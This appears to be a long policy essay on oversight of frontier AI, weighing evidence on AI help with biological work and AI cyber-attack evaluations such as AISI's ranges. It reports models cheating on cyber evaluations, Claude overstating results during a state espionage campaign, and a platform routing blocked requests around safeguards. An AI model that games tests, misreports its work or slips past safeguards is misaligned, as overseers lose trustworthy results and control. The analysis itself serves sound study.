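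The best defence of a voluntary system is that it could start at once. American oversight was still largely voluntary in December 2026, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the Democrats' hopes of legislating after they take control of Congress in the new year. Voluntary oversight is also a weakness in Britain, where *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain or stop models among the gaps in regulation.

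Anthropic has drafted a bill that would make testing compulsory for the largest developers but limit what the government can do with the results. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the threshold in California's SB 53, and the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons would not be grounds for halting a model. Requiring a judge would be a useful check on weak cases, but Anthropic has an obvious reason to want that check after what happened in June.

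The remaining dispute is about secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* replies that the reviews could give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

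It makes sense to classify the test tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold, because an enemy could learn from them what American experts consider dangerous. That risk doesn't justify hiding the rest. The framework isn't classified, as an official acknowledged in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government could publish how long reviews take, how a company can appeal and who qualifies as a trusted partner without revealing any test questions.

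### A proposal for one hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would replace the companies' separate thresholds with one public scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners with full access to the leading companies' models would work inside those companies to check that the safeguards match the level.

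The proposal would address several of the objections to Trump's order. More agencies would help set the standard, companies could not opt out, and the levels would be public. The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories.

These comparisons are helpful but imperfect. The hazard of a nuclear facility depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. An AI model's hazard depends partly on which tools it can use, how well its safeguards work and what attackers could do without it. A developer could raise the hazard by connecting the same model to new software, so examiners would have to test the whole product again after such a change. Six months may also be too short to set the levels well. A trial with enough volunteers to show where a biological level should begin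 could take most of that time.

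## Biological weapons: the evidence

The main worry about AI and biological weapons is that a model could let people without expert training do what only experts could do before. AI has helped beginners a great deal on written tasks, but in the largest laboratory trial so far it gave them at most a modest advantage.

### What the models know

The best-known test of the relevant knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out openly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model must pick out all the true ones. Guessing true or false at random on a question with five statements would give the right answer one time in 32.

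The virologists who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except an AI model or a colleague's help, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). When Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, the virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, better than 94% of them. The baseline shows only what an expert can do alone within half an hour, whereas a working virologist can spend a week on a failed experiment and ask a colleague for help.

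Scores on this test are also hard to compare when developers use different parts of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only 107 of the test's 279 questions, the ones that need no images. It describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, which is much less than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, relies on private questions that models are less likely to have seen in training. People with doctorates or equivalent experience set the baselines for its main question sets.

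| Test | Experts' score | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 22% | About 44% (o3, in April 2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute's biology questions | 38% | About 60% better than the experts, or roughly 61% |
| Its questions on biology experiments that go wrong | 44% | Almost 90% better, or a little over 80% |
| Its questions with photographs, on three laboratory tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Ahead of the experts since mid-2025 |

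The photographs matter because a beginner may not be able to describe what has gone wrong in a dish but can photograph it. Until 2025, the models' answers to questions about such photographs were far worse than the advice of a doctoral student in a suitable laboratory. Other AI models graded many of the written answers in the institute's tests, and the institute is still working out how to check their grading. Even so, the models' lead is probably too large to be explained by grading errors.

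Models can also help people write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write one for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are successes divided by failures, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the result would imply about 54% with AI, or 2.7 times as many, which is still a large gain. Graders scored the protocols out of ten and treated anything below five as missing an essential part. The institute had some AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to validate the scores, but the beginners in this comparison only had to write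 protocols.

The same report found that models were clearly weak at longer design work. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, and designing one on a computer means finding the right pieces of sequence and assembling them in a text file. Models could retrieve the pieces even without being told which ones they needed or where to look, but they struggled to complete the design and sometimes put the pieces in the wrong order.

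SecureBio found a similar limit in 2026, when it compared models with biologists who had doctorates, at least a year's experience in molecular biology and two years' experience in coding. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the models matched or beat these experts on tasks with a well-documented procedure, but had more mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity. SecureBio concluded that AI was making certain technical steps accessible to more people but could not yet carry out the whole process.

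Newer tests of this kind still measure only planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan the copying and joining of DNA, and acknowledges that this doesn't show whether a model improves results in the lab. It also gives the model only one request and no chance to ask questions, whereas a scientist would go back and forth with it, so the test could understate how useful a model is.

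### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with relevant laboratory work. Most forecasters had got its result wrong. The researchers, most of them at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people from around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

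Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions. The researchers blocked AI tools on the other group's laptops and network. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

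The volunteers had five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately;
- keeping human cells alive and growing;
- joining pieces of DNA;
- producing a virus;
- measuring genetic material.

The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The volunteers had a goal for each task and a list of stock that included items they didn't need, but nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol. They could try as often as they liked.

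The trial's main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the gap was significant. But Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. The more common two-sided test would roughly double the calculated probability of such a gap arising by chance, bringing the result close to the significance threshold. The AI group also succeeded at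 this task about six days sooner.

### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Whether a trial can detect a real effect depends on how many people take part and how many succeed. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks, and 153 volunteers would usually have been enough to detect a difference of that size. But so few people finished in either group that there was very little to compare.

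Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the benefit.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The top of the interval would be a gain of about 11 percentage points, slightly more than the 10 points that Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, assumed in his separate estimate for lone attackers. The trial found no sign of a gain that large, but it was too small to rule one out, even on the more limited tasks it tested.

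To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this sort by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that there was about an 85% probability that AI helped at all. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this pattern a positive trend.

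According to the combined estimate, models from mid-2025 probably did not triple a beginner's chance of success at such a task. The evidence that the models helped is weaker, because the researchers chose this analysis after they knew how few people had finished.

They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. Someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones, so a small early lead carries through the rest of the task. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation than it would be if the steps were independent. The pattern still suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, which could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

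The trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain anything in secret, and worked on tasks that the researchers had separated and partly simplified. It was harder in other ways, because the volunteers could study only during the sessions and had less reason to persist than a committed attacker. The models used in the trial are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do.

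### Where the models' advice failed

The volunteers' conversations with the models help explain the result. They got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For joining DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend fragments and materials, and the models often got this wrong. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the right ones about equally often.

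An expert might have noticed such mistakes, but beginners often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Still, between the second week and the eighth, volunteers with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Some volunteers may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have been the best way to ask what was wrong with them. But those who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that in its internal studies, beginners who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Neither comparison shows whether more use causes more success. Keen people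 may ask more questions and also work harder, and people may ask more questions when they are stuck. The institute has also published less detail about its studies than Hong and colleagues have about theirs.

### Why AI helped beginners more at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much larger effect when they tested beginners on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had completed four of the sets without AI, and the beginners with AI outscored them on three. Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

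The study was smaller than these results suggest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. Many answers from ten people are weaker evidence about beginners in general than the same number from hundreds of people would be.

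The multiplier also depends on a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the beginners' accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. If those figures are right, beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. The comparison with experts may also favour the beginners, because they had ample time while the experts had at most half an hour per question.

These weaknesses explain only part of the gap between the two studies, and the nature of the tasks probably explains more of it. In a written test, somebody else has already identified the problem and put it in precise technical language, so a participant can give the question to the model and copy down the reply. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them. At a lab bench, a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, realise that it matters and describe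 it well enough for the model to help.

Laboratory work involves many steps, and errors accumulate. If a model's advice is right 90% of the time at each of ten steps, it will be right at all ten only about 35% of the time. A test that marks each answer separately would still give the model 90%. Beginners can repeat a failed experiment, but each attempt may take days, and they may not know which step to change.

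The two studies are therefore compatible. AI in 2025 helped beginners a lot with finding and writing down information, and much less with using it to get a result in a laboratory. A biological attack requires both, so the laboratory trial is the better guide to the danger from beginners, even though its result is less precise. The trial is not a good guide to how much a trained biologist would gain.

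### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many biologists have long argued that tacit knowledge protects the public from amateur biological weapons. A protocol can include an instruction to handle cells gently, but people learn how gently by damaging some. Written methods leave out things that experienced workers do without thinking, and a small departure can ruin weeks of work. Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in Tokyo, had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts at biological attacks caused no known casualties. On this view, a model that could supply everything in print would still lack much of what an attacker needs.

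Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey replied in a 2025 RAND paper that safety assessments put too much weight on this barrier. They cited people who had taught themselves difficult technical work, including the Norwegian extremist who made the bomb he used in Oslo in 2011. They added that scientists have written down much of the supposedly unwritten skill, and that a model can convey it in words. They had three 2024 models describe how to recover a dangerous virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

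The bomber is a weak comparison because making explosives is chemistry, not biology, and we can't tell from one success how many people tried and failed. Brent and McKelvey also judged the models by their text, and beginners in the later laboratory trial had trouble turning better models' text into results. But Brent and McKelvey's argument shouldn't be dismissed, because some of the skill that people call tacit may be skill that nobody has bothered to explain to beginners.

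The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Far fewer managed the DNA work, where the models gave wrong sequences and wrong materials. Those details are explicit knowledge, which people can write down and check, and better models can correct mistakes of this kind.

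The low completion rate does not clearly show that tacit knowledge will keep beginners out. Part of the barrier in 2025 was that the models were bad at certain computer work, and SecureBio's comparison with experts suggests that they have since become good at some of it. A better model would make little difference to beginners if their main obstacle was a lack of tacit skill, but it could make a large difference if the main obstacle was wrong advice. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would therefore be one of the most informative tests available, preferably with enough volunteers to detect a doubling of the completion rate.

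The popularity of YouTube fits both explanations. People who preferred to watch a technique may have needed something that text could not give them. But a video can't correct the viewer's mistakes as a teacher can. Some AI models can already interpret images, and one that watched people work and corrected them as they went would be closer to a teacher than the models in the trial.

Laboratory robots may also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote instructions for a robot to join pieces of DNA. The robot completed the job in all three runs, and sequencing confirmed the results. Most of the model's early mistakes were in using the robot's programming language, and it corrected them once it was given the error messages. The result suggests that automation can work, but three runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A method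 that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about once in 20 tries. People had also set up the robot and chosen a routine procedure. Somebody working in secret would need access to such a robot and supplies for it.

### Specialised design tools

Besides language models, biologists use specialised AI tools that learn from large collections of proteins or genomes. These tools can predict what a molecule will do or propose new molecules.

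The US National Academies' finding that these tools could not design a new virus was soon partly out of date. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people. The researchers had kept viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and they started from a very small virus that biologists have studied for decades. The experiment showed that AI can design a simple working virus, but not that it could design one that spreads among people, which would be much harder and which nobody could safely test.

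Skilled scientists chose the starting point, built the viruses and found the few that worked. Tools like these are therefore mainly a concern in the hands of experts, unless language models can operate them for non-experts. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) examined that possibility for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They asked seven models which tool suits a particular job, and many scored close to 80%. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what it required.

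The researchers then had the models run two tools, one that predicts how changes in a viral protein would affect immunity and one that designs proteins. Most models could run them, but few succeeded every time. They often failed because they mishandled data. Giving a model more biological detail didn't reliably improve the results. Lee and colleagues infer that even a knowledgeable user would have trouble predicting which information would help.

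The researchers see the ability to start using such tools as a reason for more testing, and their evidence supports about that much. Running a design program is an early step in making anything, and they did not test whether the designs would work. Many of the closed-weight models also refused the riskier questions, or a filter blocked their answers. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes recent progress in the tools as steady and incremental, but adds that AI coding agents are making this kind of biology easier to get into.

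### Five cases of scientists using Claude

Experiments can show what AI would let people do, but not whether anyone is trying to do it. The best public evidence on that question is Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic says it knows of no other company that has published such evidence from its own platform.

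| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to change how it spreads and evades immunity, at a military institute | Edited research documents, after refusing to help with a grant application | Blocked the original requests; the platform the scientists used later sent such requests to other companies' models |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to Claude's weakest models |
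| How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with painkillers as one aim | Helped build both | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

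Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Work on how a virus adapts to mammals can help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain, but it can also produce knowledge or organisms that somebody could misuse. Research on toxins can also be misused, though some toxins have become medicines.

The scientists' efforts to hide are weaker evidence of bad intent than they first appear, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude where they worked. Even a researcher with a harmless project there would have to conceal their location to use it. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The access restriction doesn't explain as easily why the scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identity vague in progress reports. That instruction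 might suggest a weapons programme, but researchers also keep unpublished or government-funded work secret for other reasons.

Even a scientist who means no harm could be contributing to a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic science or defence. The purpose of a project can depend on people who never use the model, so intent is hard to judge from conversations alone, and a suspicion of weapons work is hard to disprove.

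Nobody outside Anthropic can check much of this. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It also had some commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should offer their models' strongest biological abilities through programmes for trusted users. The conclusion may well be right, but independent investigators should see the underlying cases before governments rely on them.

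The cases are much better evidence about access. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya work in May 2026, the platform's operator was back within days. The operator had Claude write much of the code that sent sensitive requests to more permissive models, and described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Blocking a request can therefore limit a company's own contribution without stopping the research. The bird flu case is more encouraging, because Anthropic's filters left the scientist with models that the company thinks gave limited and mainly clerical help.

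The cases are very weak evidence for the original worry that AI turns beginners into experts. These people already had the training, and some of them probably had the organisms. They were using AI to work faster. Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is close.

### Whether experts matter more

The cases do support a different worry, that AI may be more dangerous in the hands of people who already know some biology. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the laboratory trial, argues that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing, because AI will help experts before it helps beginners and experts are the more realistic source of a catastrophe.

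This is plausible because experts can recognise bad advice, ask precise questions and carry out the answers, all of which beginners in the trial found difficult. Modest help with an expert's hardest step could matter more than a lot of help for a beginner who would fail anyway. Hong and colleagues also note that trained researchers have worked successfully with AI systems in other studies.

But beginners far outnumber experts, so making the work feasible for them would add many possible attackers, while speeding up experts would add none. Experts also work among colleagues who might notice something wrong, though a state programme would have no such check. Testers need to study both groups, and there is less public evidence on experts. A good trial with experts would be difficult to run because few can spare eight weeks, and the tasks would have to be hard enough to challenge them but still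 safe to publish.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's thresholds partly reflect this division. CB-1 covers the ability to help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers the ability to help make new ones. In July 2026 Anthropic said it would treat Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It judged that the model posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

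The laboratory trial helps show how to read the cautious phrase "treat as having". The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra protections as a precaution, and the volunteers who could use Opus 4 and its rivals got at most a modest benefit. Opus 5 is much more capable, but the CB-1 label doesn't mean that anyone has watched beginners make a harmless equivalent of a known weapon with Opus 5's help.

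Anthropic has become less certain about the higher threshold. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* similarly says that Fable 5, the version with added protections, could give a malicious actor abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. That claim rests on the company's assessments of what the model can do rather than on a published trial with people.

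Anthropic built Opus 5, wrote the CB-2 threshold, and judged that the model falls below it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed part of Anthropic's risk reporting. As its title indicates, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns the danger that AI automates research, not chemical or biological weapons. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have the access and the specialists to check the biological findings, but they publish little about their tests in this area. Without a public external review, people outside Anthropic have to take most of the CB-1 and CB-2 judgements on trust.

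## Cyberattacks: the evidence

Testers can measure cyber ability more directly than biological ability, because they can give a model the real task instead of a harmless substitute. A model that takes over a practice network has carried out a real attack on expendable machines. The results have also changed very quickly. In April 2026, the best model took over a small, poorly defended network in three out of ten attempts. By December, two models were taking over a well-protected network in every run they finished.

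### Why testers can measure cyber ability directly

A cyber range can run the same software as a real company's network, so attacking it is close to attacking a real network, even though the company is fictional. Success is also usually easy to check, because testers give the model a specific goal, such as finding a short piece of text hidden on a machine or taking control of a named account.

Testers can also repeat a cyber test quickly. They can reset a range the same day or run ten copies of a model at once, whereas the laboratory trial with beginners took eight weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) normally gives each model ten attempts at each task.

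The need for tacit knowledge is much less of a barrier to cyberattacks, because nearly all of the work happens on a computer and a model can do it itself. This makes uplift a less useful measure, since someone who gives a model a goal may get a successful attack without becoming any better at hacking. AISI's hardest test therefore measures what a model does alone, and the institute did not measure how much the same model would help a human attacker.

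Even a successful test result can be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a fault in the test may not have shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers have to read the record of what it did as well as the score.

Scores also depend on the tools and the amount of computing that testers provide. AISI once raised a model's score by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the instructions and software around it. The improved setup could also match the score of a basic setup with about 13% of the computing.

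### How fast the scores have risen

AISI sorts its shorter cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years. The best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed more than 85%, and that several rivals scored about as well. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

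Success rates stop being informative as they approach 100%, so AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Task length grows nearly threefold a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. The later estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason step by step, so part of the difference may come from leaving out slower years.

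Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is about five doublings, which would take a little over three years at the first rate and just under two at the second. Mythos Preview reached eight hours within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. It completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well. AISI says it can't yet tell whether these two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

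The doubling times are approximate. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and it had few timings for the six longest. Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on any one model. METR's data on software tasks, a broader skill, give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and the best models now succeed too often for the set to measure them properly. AISI could calculate a figure only by limiting how much computing each model used, and nobody has a reliable doubling time for the models of late 2026.

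AISI attributes much of the improvement to general progress in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a company that builds a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at hacking, even without training it to hack.

### From an undefended network to a hardened one

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test whether models could carry out such a sequence. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

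A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that improvement alone could be luck. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, a gap of three or more successes would occur in about one in four such comparisons. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range involving industrial systems that no model had completed before. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that the newer version was better.

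| AISI's report | Model | Range | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
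| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The two earlier ranges were easy targets. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. With a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker who can try ten times under those conditions will almost certainly succeed at least once. But in a defended network, the first failure may alert someone who then locks the attacker out.

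AISI built a harder range, "Zero Energy", which imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the research section's computers in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs and mentions that an unrelated fault cut one short. The result is unlikely to be luck, because a model that succeeded only three-quarters of the time would have about a one in thirty chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs.

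The models also formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "just over five hours" in some news reports was probably the fastest run.

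Zero Energy differed from a real, well-run company in several ways. It had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team and no AI system responding to the attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off one of the built-in Windows protections, which didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. AISI will correct this and plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

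Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could avoid a capable security team. He added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

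Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has some evidence on how much the missing defenders matter. Irregular, a private company that tests models, compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on separate skills. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for Sol, and 52% on evading detection, against 51%. Because Astra improved at breaking in but barely at hiding, a watchful security team is probably a more useful defence than the Zero Energy result might suggest.

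The range became obsolete quickly, which is a problem in itself. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the test had been expected to last until 2027, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. A range that every new model can finish shows only that they are all above a certain level of ability. AISI says its results are "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for the models' ability with safeguards off. It doesn't follow that attackers will do at least this well against a company that is actively defending itself.

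### OpenAI's levels, from High to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber ability. A model counts as "High" if it removes existing obstacles to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model counts as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

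OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber, on 5 February 2026. It applied the label as a precaution, as it had for ChatGPT agent in biology. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical, the next level up. On 1 September, about seven months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, it said that Astra was Critical.

The second label is a firmer claim than the first. OpenAI says that Astra meets the threshold and, with the right tools and access, can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Irregular agrees that the model could endanger real systems, but it found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets in its tests. Both findings can be true because "well-protected" and "fully hardened" have no agreed definitions. A company could raise or lower a model's level by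 choosing different test targets.

Because of the label, OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly inside the company, encrypted its files, began monitoring everything it does and required checks on its behaviour before staff could use it. The company also trained Astra to refuse more requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

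This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still gets through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky, so a persistent user may lose access before succeeding. AISI wrote in its 2025 trends report that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and that these were often much easier to find outside biology.

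Safeguards also do little for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber skills matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models would reach Astra's September 2026 level between January and April 2027. This is only a projection, and AISI and CAISI found in July that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models. But it gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare before Astra's level of skill is available to anyone with enough computing power.

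### AI in real attacks

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but got into only a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

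Outside security researchers had doubts about Anthropic's account. Anthropic published almost none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to check it or look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, questioned how attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work or by presenting public information as secret.

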